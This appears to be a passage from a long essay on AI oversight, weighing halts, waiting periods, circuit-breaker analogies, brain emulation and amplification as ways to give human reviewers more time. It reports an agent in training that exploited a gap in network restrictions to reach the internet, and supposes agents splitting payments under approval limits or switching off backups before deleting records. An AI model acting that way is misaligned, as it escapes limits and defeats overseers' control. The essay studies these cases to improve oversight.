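With ten games at each speed, the fall from ten wins to seven could be chance, but the fall to two almost certainly isn't. In one losing game, the model correctly recognised an attack and listed the buildings it needed. By then it had only one building that could train soldiers and 12,120 unspent units of the game's main currency.

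In an earlier study, where the game paused until the model answered, the same model won 11 of 20 games against a much stronger built-in player. When Leong let the game continue without waiting for answers, the model lost every game against that player, even with no added delay.

So a slow player can lose to a much weaker fast one when events continue while it thinks. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who may have to stop an AI that is moving fast towards something harmful, since slowing the AI would give its opponents an advantage. But the test probably exaggerates this benefit, because nobody had trained GPT-3.5 to play slowly, and a player that knew it was slow could rely on defences that work without orders.

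The test provides very little evidence about oversight, because the weak player won by acting sooner and never had to judge the strong one's plans. An overseer has to decide whether a plan is safe, and many harmful plans do not depend on speed. For example, a hidden flaw in medical software does the same damage however long the AI took to write it.

### Whether time can replace ability

Leong's formula multiplies quality by speed, which implies that a mind with a thousandth of the quality could keep up if it ran a thousand times faster. A familiar objection is that a chimpanzee would not discover relativity even in a million years, because it lacks the concepts and language it would need to start.

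The drift-diffusion model leads to the same conclusion, since a reviewer with zero drift gains no evidence toward the right answer and would still be guessing however long they had. Skilled people from outside the field scored close to chance on the GPQA science questions.

Leong could reply that people, unlike chimpanzees, are above a threshold of general intelligence and so could eventually understand anything a more capable mind produced. That is a conjecture, but overseers only have to check a plan, which can take far less ability than inventing one. Thousands of students who could never have discovered relativity learn it every year, and astronomers without Einstein's ability could test his prediction about starlight during an eclipse, while a chimpanzee could neither learn the theory nor test it.

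The dispute therefore depends on whether a person checking a very capable AI is more like the student or more like the chimpanzee, and the answer probably varies by task. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof however clever its author was, but there is no such test for a hospital reorganisation plan, and the plan's faults may take years to appear.

Researchers could test directly whether more time helps by planting faults in a strong model's plans and giving a weaker model, or a person, ten, a hundred and a thousand minutes to find them. If the catch rate kept rising, slowing the AI would help the reviewer understand the plans better. If it levelled off at 60%, the reviewer would miss the remaining faults however slowly the AI ran. Leong hoped to run an experiment of this kind, but the StarCraft games were not one.

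### Holding the consequential actions

Stock exchanges have a lot of experience pausing fast automated trading so that people can catch up. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official account by the two federal agencies that regulate US markets, describes how an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the most important share-index future for five seconds during the crash. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

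Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing, so if the pause helped, it did so mainly by interrupting a chain of automatic selling. We cannot know whether the price would have recovered without the pause. Some individual shares kept falling until they traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The rules that followed give people more time to think. Shares in most large companies may not trade at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction. Exchanges also halt trading across the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Investors can use these pauses to check whether any news explains the fall.

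It is less clear whether halts calm markets. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts with similar periods of uninterrupted trading that had price changes of the same size. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher and prices were 50 to 115% more volatile than after the comparison periods. Some of this turbulence may have been caused by news, because exchanges often halt a share when a major announcement is coming.

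A halt that people can see coming may also cause the rush it was meant to prevent. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) sets out the theory that traders who fear being unable to sell later will sell now, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

China provided an example in January 2016, when new rules stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening, and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Investors had been given 15 minutes to think, and the sensible choice for each was to sell before the next halt. The regulator suspended the rules that evening, four days after they began.

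Price limits do not always cause such a rush. *The Influence of Daily Price Limits on Trading in Nikkei Futures* (Berkman and Steenbeek, 1998) compared futures on the same Japanese index in Osaka, where price limits were strict, and in Singapore, where they were looser. It found no sign that Osaka's limits drew prices towards them. China's two thresholds were very close together, which probably made its rules unusually bad.

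An organisation that holds an AI agent's actions for approval could face a similar problem. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent trained to finish jobs quickly may learn to split a $54,000 payment into six of $9,000. A limit on the day's total would be harder to get round. The organisation should also check whether risky actions cluster just below its limits, as it would with human staff.

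### When the decision cannot wait

Delaying an action makes sense only if the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents would. Reactor designers avoid this problem by building plants that stay safe for thirty minutes without an operator, but an army under attack can't wait that long.

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale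 Imagery* (2026).

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers working in parallel could spend longer than that on each. If 42 were on duty around the clock, each target could get an hour of review. How long the reviewers actually had is not publicly established, and neither is Maven's part in choosing the school.

If outdated intelligence was the cause, another hour with the same file would have achieved little, but a recent photograph or a call to someone who knew the town might have revealed the mistake in minutes. Waiting for such a check is least risky when the target is a building, which will usually still be there an hour later, while a missile launcher that is about to fire may be gone. A single waiting time for every strike would therefore be too long when the target is such a launcher, and it might still not allow enough time to check a building.

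### What a 35-second halt gives a person

A person watching a running AI needs a way to stop it so that she has time to think. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models across the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

Those 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided, and other steps can take much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to question a chatbot on the public internet. The company's monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it manually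 about two and a half hours after the alert.

That makes 162 minutes from the first question to the end. If the employee had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and a 35-second halt had worked, the total would have been about 16 minutes, including the 12 minutes before anyone knew there was a problem. Stan does not report how staff spent the time after acknowledging the alert, so it is unclear whether they hesitated or struggled to find a way to stop the run.

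A fast, reversible halt is useful mainly because it lets people stop the AI first and think afterwards. Suppose a needless pause wastes one hour of work and a real incident would do damage equivalent to 1,000 hours of work. The overseer should then pause the job if she thinks the chance of an incident is above about one in a thousand. She can reach that level of suspicion in seconds, then take days to decide whether to restart the model. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in September. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided never to resume training the model involved.

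Being able to halt a model cannot replace approving irreversible actions beforehand. Even at a tenth of Mercury 2's speed, a model would write about 2,500 words in 35 seconds, and a command that deletes a database takes fewer than ten words. Halting is also harder once a model is in wide use, because it may run in many data centres around the world, some outside its developer's control.

### Delaying the next model

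Pacing proposals would give time to people who never see an individual request. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Its reason, quoted in Reece (2026), is that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

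Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across all the leading companies. Governments could already delay particular models, though. By the time of the letter, export controls had taken two of Anthropic's models out of use for several weeks, and US officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

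In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November he proposed that a new model significantly more capable than earlier ones should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to help build still stronger models. A government agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, generation after generation, without human understanding. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait on its own.

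### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because the developer can carry on with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 60 days the old model helps researchers do what the new one would have helped them do in 40, so the wait sets them back by 20 days. In general, a wait of D days for a model that multiplies research speed by s costs

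D(1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay research by 54 days. A waiting period therefore causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a more detailed model of AI progress. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that could do nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

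Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because it postponed one large training run while other research continued. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low. A six-week delay can therefore be a serious commercial sacrifice and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

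Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would give humanity at most 84 extra days, assuming all progress stops during each wait. If work continued with the old model and each new generation made research 1.5 times as fast, the total would be 28 days. He compares Amodei's plan to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

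### What reviewers would do with sixty days

Sixty days would be wasted if nobody had the access or the staff to use them. Amodei's other proposals would provide some of both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work when it announced its six-week delay.

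Twenty evaluators who spent the whole 60 days on one new model, working eight-hour days with weekends off, would have about 6,900 hours between them. If checking work took as long as doing it, they could examine about 250 pieces that would each take an expert 27 hours. If they found nothing wrong in any of them, they could be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 1.2% of such tasks. That is reassuring for a tool that someone uses ten times a year, but a developer might run a model on millions of tasks, and it could still misbehave in tens of thousands of them.

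The evaluators would do better to spend the 60 days on work that rushed reviewers cannot do. They could build situations designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, search its training records for earlier signs of trouble, and rerun experiments that gave odd results. Extra time helped patent examiners and machine-learning engineers most when it brought them new evidence, and the evaluators could collect a lot of evidence in 60 days.

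If evaluators have no reliable test for whether a model would behave well once nobody could stop it, two months is not long enough to invent one. Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe. He believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping on the research. If Lifland is right, the waiting periods would mostly let people apply today's inadequate tests more thoroughly.

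A fixed number of days is also a crude rule. A reviewer who stops when her evidence is strong enough does better than one with a fixed deadline, and the same should hold for reviewing a model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. But Anthropic would be judging its own progress, and it has a large financial interest in the answer.

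The proposed wait also covers only the use of a model to improve future models. Unless another rule stopped it, a developer could sell the model immediately, and evaluators might discover a fault after millions of people had started using it. Amodei would let the government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, but officials would need the evaluators' findings before the release.

### Slowing down when rivals do not

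A company that waits alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders who increasingly agree that AI may need to slow down but can't risk doing so alone. Some outsiders doubt the leaders' warnings. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw Anthropic's earlier call for a pause as business strategy, since it came days after the company had filed to sell shares to the public.

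In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei argues in its defence that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

A company with a lead can use some of it for safety. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this "burning a lead". In the example where a 60-day wait delays a company by 20 days, a company two months ahead could wait three times before its rivals caught up. After that it would have to choose between racing and dropping out.

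Carlsmith argues that rivals may have less reason to race than people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country races to build superintelligent AI first, 60% if a rival country gets there first, and 10% if neither races, in which case neither dominates the world that follows. If the rival races, your country does better by racing too. But if the rival goes slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so your country may prefer to go slowly as well.

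Whether a country would prefer to race against a rival that is going slowly depends on how much it dislikes that rival. Suppose the country values extinction at 0, a surviving world that it leads at 1, one led by its rival at v, and the balanced world halfway between the last two. Rushing while the rival goes slowly is then worth 0.5, and going slowly together is worth 0.45(1 + v), which is higher if v is more than about 0.11. The country would therefore prefer to race only if it thought a rival-led world was almost as bad as extinction.

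Before slowing down, a country must also believe that its rival is holding back. With v at 0.5, and an even chance of winning if both countries race, going slowly is the better choice only if the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Inspections and other ways of checking on rivals are valuable largely because they can provide this assurance. Carlsmith warns that some governments or companies may not believe in the danger at all and would race regardless.

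International agreement matters more to people who want a long slowdown. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland replies, in effect, that the US lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires. He wants companies to pause AI research while governments try to negotiate.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. She lists several that people have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetic modification. But caution can also do harm, as in her example of US regulators banning human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A long delay to AI could likewise postpone medical treatments that would have saved people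 alive now.

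## Would human minds that ran faster make better overseers?

An organisation could in principle speed up the people who check an AI instead of slowing the AI down. The most literal way would be whole brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person would, but faster. Nobody has built one, and the first will probably arrive too late to oversee the AI systems that companies are developing now. The idea still helps separate what faster thinking could do for oversight from everything else a reviewer needs.

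### What an emulation would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To emulate it, researchers would need a map of those connections and their strengths. They would also need to know how each kind of neuron responds to signals and how synapses change as a person learns. Every practical way of making such a map involves cutting the brain into thin slices, which destroys it.

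By 2026 the most advanced simulation of a whole animal reproduced the basic movements of a worm with 302 neurons but could not learn. Optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation in the late 2040s, with an uncertainty of decades. Advanced AI would speed up the analysis, but growing neurons for experiments, preparing tissue and testing the method on mice would still take months. Even a very capable AI would probably need a year or more to produce a human emulation. Emulations could therefore oversee the most dangerous systems only if governments had halted AI development for long enough to build the emulations first.

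They would also be expensive. Holding one brain's synapses in memory would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI and would cost about $40,000 an hour in total. Such an emulation might reach five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the chips must exchange results after each step. That leaves them 20 microseconds per step at five times human speed, but only about a quarter of a microsecond at 365 times, which is less than a single exchange of messages between computers takes.

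In the earlier example, giving ten minutes to each of 600 requests an hour took 100 human reviewers. At $200 an hour each, they would cost $20,000 an hour. Twenty emulations at five times human speed could do the same amount of thinking for $800,000.

Supporters of human emulation think the benefits could justify a huge effort. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and others discuss a 2023 plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, that might produce a human emulation before 2040 with unlimited funding. Emulated safety researchers could keep up with AI by running faster, without anyone having to slow the AI down. An emulated human might also be easier to trust than a language model.

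The participants estimated that scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes costing $120 billion. X-ray machines might do it for $3 billion, but only if the shape of a synapse reveals which proteins it contains. One participant thought there was about a 70% chance that identifying these proteins would be a serious obstacle. Cheaper scanning would not make the finished emulation cheaper to run, so the supporters' case depends on much better hardware or on a strong reason to want a human mind in particular.

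### A year of thought by tomorrow

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers a much larger speedup in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber comes from the cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and between openings a year passes for the people inside, so they live 365 times as fast as everyone else. They cannot leave early or communicate with anyone outside, and they have only what they brought with them.

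Programmers in the chamber could clear a year's backlog of software bugs by the next day. Financial analysts could study market data they had copied beforehand, and mathematicians could work on proofs. But nobody could run a drug trial, show a prototype to customers or replace a part that broke in the second week. Even a researcher who only wanted to combine the results of published studies might get stuck, because papers often leave out figures she would have to request from their authors.

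Isolation would also make mistakes last longer, because a group could spend months on a wrong approach with no outsider to point out the standard solution. The occupants would age a year for every day that passed outside, so few people would want to go in often. Gwern concludes that the chamber would be worthwhile mainly in races, where a company might pay millions to get a year ahead of its rivals.

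The chamber would have some use, because overseeing a fast AI partly depends on speed. Twenty evaluators with 60 days to examine a new model had about 6,900 working hours between them. If they went into the chamber instead and kept the same working week, a year would pass inside, and they would come out the next day having done about 41,700 hours of work. They could take in the model's code, its training records and computers to run it on. But they could not ask the developers why they had changed a setting, or watch how the public used the model. If they left a vital log behind, they might wait most of a year in chamber time to get it.

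### How much sooner the work gets done

Gwern explains these limits with Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a job becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the job is pure thought and the thinking runs S times as fast, the whole job runs

1/((1 − p) + p/S)

times as fast. Take a review with eight hours of thinking and two hours of waiting for tests to run. At 365 times human speed the thinking takes 79 seconds, but the tests still take two hours. The review finishes just under five times as fast, and no amount of extra speed could make it more than five times as fast.

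| Share of the job that is thought | Thinking 5 times as fast | 20 times | 365 times | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 19.0 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 78.7 | 100 |

If a fifth of a job is waiting, an emulation running at five times human speed already gets more than half of the possible gain. Much faster emulations would be worth building only for jobs that consist almost entirely of thinking, and few oversight tasks do.

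| Oversight task | What a faster mind would speed up | What would take as long as before |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a written proof | Nearly all of it | Finding a source the proof relies on |
| Looking for a hidden flaw in code | Reading the code | Running the program |
| Approving the deletion of old records | Reading the plan | Restoring some records from the backup |
| Approving a strike on a building | Reading the file | Getting a recent photograph |
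| Evaluating a new model | Designing tests and studying the results | Running the tests and questioning the developers |

If reading the deletion plan takes ten minutes and testing the backup takes thirty, a reviewer who thought infinitely fast would cut the total from forty minutes to thirty.

This is a serious weakness because extra time helps most when it brings new evidence, and reviewers usually have to wait for that evidence. Proofs and code are partial exceptions, since nearly everything a reviewer needs is already on the page. But computers can already check formal proofs, and reviewers can run automatic tests on code, so a faster human is also less necessary for these tasks.

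Amdahl's law limits how much sooner a fixed amount of work can finish, but not how much thinking fits before a deadline. If an approval is due in ten minutes and the tests take two of them, an emulation running at 365 times human speed could do almost 49 hours of thinking in the other eight. That might well expose a flaw that depends on how two distant parts of a program interact, but it would achieve very little if the overseer had only a four-line summary to think about.

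### What an emulation could do that the chamber could not

Gwern thinks people who dismiss fast emulations often imagine them shut in something like the chamber, and gives four reasons why an emulation would be better off than a person in the chamber. An emulation could stay in contact with the outside world, and while it waited for a reply it could switch to another task or slow down to normal speed. It could rely on the world's power stations and chip factories, whereas people in the chamber would have to bring their own supplies. Its operators could modify it in ways that are impossible with a biological brain. And it would not age, so it could spend decades of subjective time on study.

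Being able to switch tasks matters most for oversight. At 365 times human speed, one emulated reviewer could give ten minutes' thought to each of 2,190 requests an hour, more than three times as many as the fifty agents make. Each deletion would still have to wait thirty minutes for its backup test, but if the tests could run side by side, she could review other requests in the meantime. Amdahl's law would then limit how quickly she could answer each request without reducing the number she could handle.

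The chamber has an advantage over emulation because it speeds up computers along with people. An emulated reviewer would have to use computers that still ran at normal speed. In subjective time, a web page that loads in one second would take her six minutes, and a ten-minute test or phone call to a colleague would take two and a half days. By the time the backup test finished, she would have done more than a week of other work and might need to reread the deletion plan.

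Operators could also copy an emulation, but copies of one person would share her blind spots. A thousand copies of a careful reviewer could review a thousand times as many requests. If they all judged the same request, though, their average would probably be little more accurate than the average of single judgements from two different people, as with one person's repeated guesses. An organisation that could afford several emulations would do better to scan several people than to copy one.

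### Judgement over subjective years

A reviewer who ran at 365 times human speed would live through thirty years in a month. Nobody knows what that would do to her judgement. A few minutes of thought without new information can make people's opinions more extreme, and no experiment has tested anything close to thirty years of it.

Philosophers and AI researchers have considered an even longer period of thought. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a goal for a powerful AI without first listing what is good. Nick Bostrom had called this approach indirect normativity because it specifies a way to find the answer rather than the answer itself. Christiano's version starts with a precise mathematical description of one person's brain, then imagines that person in a simulated environment with an unlimited computer and as much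 time as she wants. She eventually settles on a way of scoring outcomes, and the AI's goal is to achieve a high score.

The AI could reason about how this simulation would probably end without running it, much as we can be confident that a decent person who thought for a century would still condemn torture. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

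The imagined person is in effect an overseer with no deadline, so doubts about her judgement also apply to any emulation that thinks for decades. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one critic imagined kidnapping someone and making him spend his life in a box deciding an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. The critic suggested the captive might become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would start by making herself a very pleasant place to work, with a community of other emulated people.

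That answers the complaint about loneliness but creates other problems. She would have to design a whole society before she had done the thinking that was supposed to make her wise, and small early choices could change everything that followed. She might create an attractive companion, then other pleasures, and never return to the question. She would also have to keep her own values, and those of everyone she created, from drifting. Christiano himself pointed out that a person who realised she was hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people. Emulations might also put their own interests ahead of those of the biological humans they were meant to serve.

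The computer engineer Wei Dai developed the worry about unfamiliar conditions in two December 2018 posts in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai suspects that human values do too. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to have feelings. Would it be wrong to switch the game off, and would saving a copy first make a difference? Our instincts developed in a world without such cases, so they may be a poor guide. An emulation that lived for decades at high speed might constantly face such questions, including some about its own copies.

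Dai suggests that an emulated person in a familiar, safe and supportive environment, with other people around her, could be safer than a real person whom powerful outsiders can manipulate. One critic replied that reflection is dangerous and that instinct protects against it, since someone can reason her way to a theory that justifies mass killing while still feeling that it is wrong. Dai answered that each can check the other. That would be a reason for an emulated reviewer to look again when she strongly feels that something is wrong, even after a year of argument in its favour.

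Christiano also replied to the concern that a sheltered person would know too little about the real world, arguing that she could choose to have any experience she thought would improve her views. This works only if she can tell in advance whether an experience would improve her views or corrupt them.

Carlsmith (2021) raises a more basic problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the theory that you ought to value whatever an ideal version of you would value. To apply it, someone must decide which conditions are ideal, and that choice already depends on values. A religious person might want her ideal self to spend years in prayer, while a scientist might want hers to spend them in argument. If these conditions led the same person to different conclusions, the theory would not determine which was right. Carlsmith therefore thinks people cannot leave every decision to the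 selves they would become, and have to decide for themselves who to be, often before any long reflection is possible.

He still accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and many oversight questions involve such mistakes. An overseer who wants to keep her customers' records can be wrong about whether the backup works, and she can correct that mistake with more thought and evidence, whatever her philosophy. But whether a hospital should close a small rural ward to shorten waiting times in the city depends partly on how much weight each group of patients deserves. An emulation might answer that question differently after twenty subjective years than after one, and its employer would have no neutral way to tell whether its values had improved or only changed.

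A simple model shows how drift could limit the value of long thought. Suppose that a reviewer estimates the chance that a plan will do serious harm, and that errors due to too little thinking have a variance of 100/t after t years. Suppose too that her values and assumptions wander at random, which adds a variance of t. The typical error is then

√(100/t + t) percentage points.

That is about 10 points after one year, 4.5 after ten, and 10 again after a hundred. If her views drifted faster, the best time to stop would come sooner. The numbers are invented, and some of what outsiders see as drift might be progress. But at 365 times human speed, ten subjective years pass in ten days, so an organisation could pass the best stopping point before its managers met to discuss it.

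Emulation would at least make drift easier to study. Researchers could give several copies of one person the same question and the same evidence in different orders, then compare their conclusions after a subjective month, a year and a decade. If the copies reached very different conclusions, most of them must have gone wrong or the question must have no single answer. If they agreed, their conclusion would not depend on small early choices, although they could all share a bias they started with.

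### Whether to trust the emulation itself

The argument for using an emulation rather than an AI system as an overseer is that it would have human values and familiar human faults, but this holds only if the emulation is accurate. Small chemical differences can have large effects on a mind. Some sedatives impair memory, antidepressants change how people respond to emotions, and a few nights without sleep ruin concentration. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change might resemble the original person after years on an untested drug.

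Many existing brain simulations leave out those changes. A human emulation built that way might talk sensibly for a few minutes but could not form new memories, so it would be a poor reviewer of an agent's work. If the agent switched off the backups in step 3 and deleted the records in step 40, the emulation might have forgotten step 3 by the time it reached step 40.

Engineers might use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. The result could behave like a person for thirty seconds and then become steadily less human. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* distinguishes human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and act human but work differently inside. One participant expects that experiments could tell the two apart by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a living brain's.

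Such experiments would be easiest for short tasks and hardest for the long deliberation that makes emulation attractive. Observing how an emulation changed over ten years of its own experience would take two years at five times human speed. The scan would have destroyed the original brain, so there would be no living person to compare the emulation with. Even if the person had survived, a perfect copy would soon differ from them because it would have lived a different life. Researchers have also put far more work into inspecting and testing language models than into understanding simulated brains.

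Even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would be hard to supervise. After one day at 365 times human speed, she would have a year of reasoning behind her decisions, and her human colleagues would have had one working day to follow it. They would be as far behind her as they had been behind the AI. They could ask a second emulation, preferably of a different person, to check her, but they would then have to trust the two together.

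Her employer could limit the danger by giving her only the power to delay or refuse an action, and by restarting her from a saved copy after every subjective week. Her values would then have little time to drift. But she would forget everything she had learned about the AI, except what she had written down for the next copy, and each restart would erase a week of what may be a real person's life.

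## Can many short judgements do the work of one long deliberation?

Amplification combines short judgements to do the work of a long deliberation, without requiring any human mind to run faster than normal. Its workers start afresh every few minutes, whereas an emulated reviewer might restart every week. Dividing the work cleverly is meant to make up for what the workers forget.

### How amplification works

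*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of an official who must choose between two designs for a city's transport system. She can't study everything herself, so she asks assistants which design would be more useful, which would cost less and what could go wrong with each. The assistant who gets the question about cost splits it into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The official then reads the answers and decides how much each consideration matters. The paper proposes using copies of an AI model as the assistants.

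The model starts out giving random answers, so at first the person can answer only the questions she could have handled alone. The model learns to copy those answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them among several copies of the model, and the model learns to give the resulting answers directly. Each round starts from a better model than the last. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

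Beth Barnes, a researcher who has worked on these schemes, described the effect on the podcast AXRP (2021). The first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The next imitates a team that uses the first model, so it does the work of a tree of questions two levels deep. Each repetition adds a level. After training, the developer no longer needs the tree and can ask the final model directly.

The tasks are short partly because developers can record thousands of examples of what people do in ten minutes, but not of what they conclude after ten years.

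Christiano and colleagues tested the training on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. To find its position after 40 shuffles, you can ask where it is after 20, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program written by the researchers did the splitting, so the tests don't show whether people can split the questions that matter to them.

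### A tree of 11,111 judgements

Suppose a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can pass ten subquestions to assistants. Each assistant also has 15 minutes and can pass on ten more, and so on until there are four levels of assistants below the first person.

| Level | People | Hours of thought |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.25 |
| First level below | 10 | 2.5 |
| Second | 100 | 25 |
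| Third | 1,000 | 250 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 11,111 | about 2,800 |

That is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If everyone on a level works at the same time, the five 15-minute levels take only 75 minutes. At $200 an hour per person, one answer would cost more than half a million dollars, so the scheme is practical only if models do nearly all the work.

The 75-minute figure holds only if each person can ask all ten subquestions at once. They can't in the shuffling puzzle, because the second question depends on the answer to the first. If people had to answer the questions in the tree one at a time, the work would take the full 2,800 hours, or nearly four months without a break. A model that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would still need 28 hours.

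A bigger tree also doesn't let the person at the top read any faster. She has at most 90 seconds for each of her ten answers, enough to read about 360 words. Each answer draws on 278 hours of work, but she sees only what fits into those 360 words. *Factored Cognition*, a project of Ought, a research organisation that studied this approach, includes a thought experiment in which everyone has 100 assistants instead of ten. Two levels of assistants would then provide about 2,500 hours of thought in 45 minutes, but each person would have nine seconds per answer.

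### Whether hard questions come apart

Amplification assumes that people can split hard questions into short ones that somebody can answer without knowing the rest. Christiano and colleagues need only a weak version of this assumption to start training. If a person with ten copies of the model does 10% better than one copy alone, the model can learn from the result, even if the teamwork was very inefficient. But the model can learn to answer very hard questions only if the gains continue over many rounds.

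Mistakes can also build up. If the final answer depends on all 11,111 judgements being right and each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that none is wrong is about 1 in 67,000. If three people made each judgement and the majority decided, the chance would rise to 97%, provided their mistakes were independent. Some answers don't depend on every judgement being right. An estimate of a transport system's cost can still be useful if a few figures are wrong, though a single wrong step makes a proof invalid.

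An old experiment by the research group EleutherAI shows the problem on a small scale. GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems with nested brackets, either in one go or one step at a time. Working in steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest problems, and from 2% to 17% on problems with three levels of nesting. It helped every time, but the deeper the nesting, the more often some step went wrong. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so these percentages are out of date.

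A tree of reviewers can sometimes make up for a lack of insight by checking every combination of steps. If two reviewers each read half of an agent's 40-step log, both might miss that the agent switched off the backups in step 3 and deleted the records in step 40. A tree could give each of the 780 possible pairs of steps to a different person and ask whether the two are dangerous together. The 10,000 people at the bottom of the tree could even check all 9,880 groups of three. They could not check all 91,390 groups of four, and an agent that worked for 27 hours might take thousands of steps. At that size, somebody has to guess which steps belong together, which takes some understanding of the whole job.

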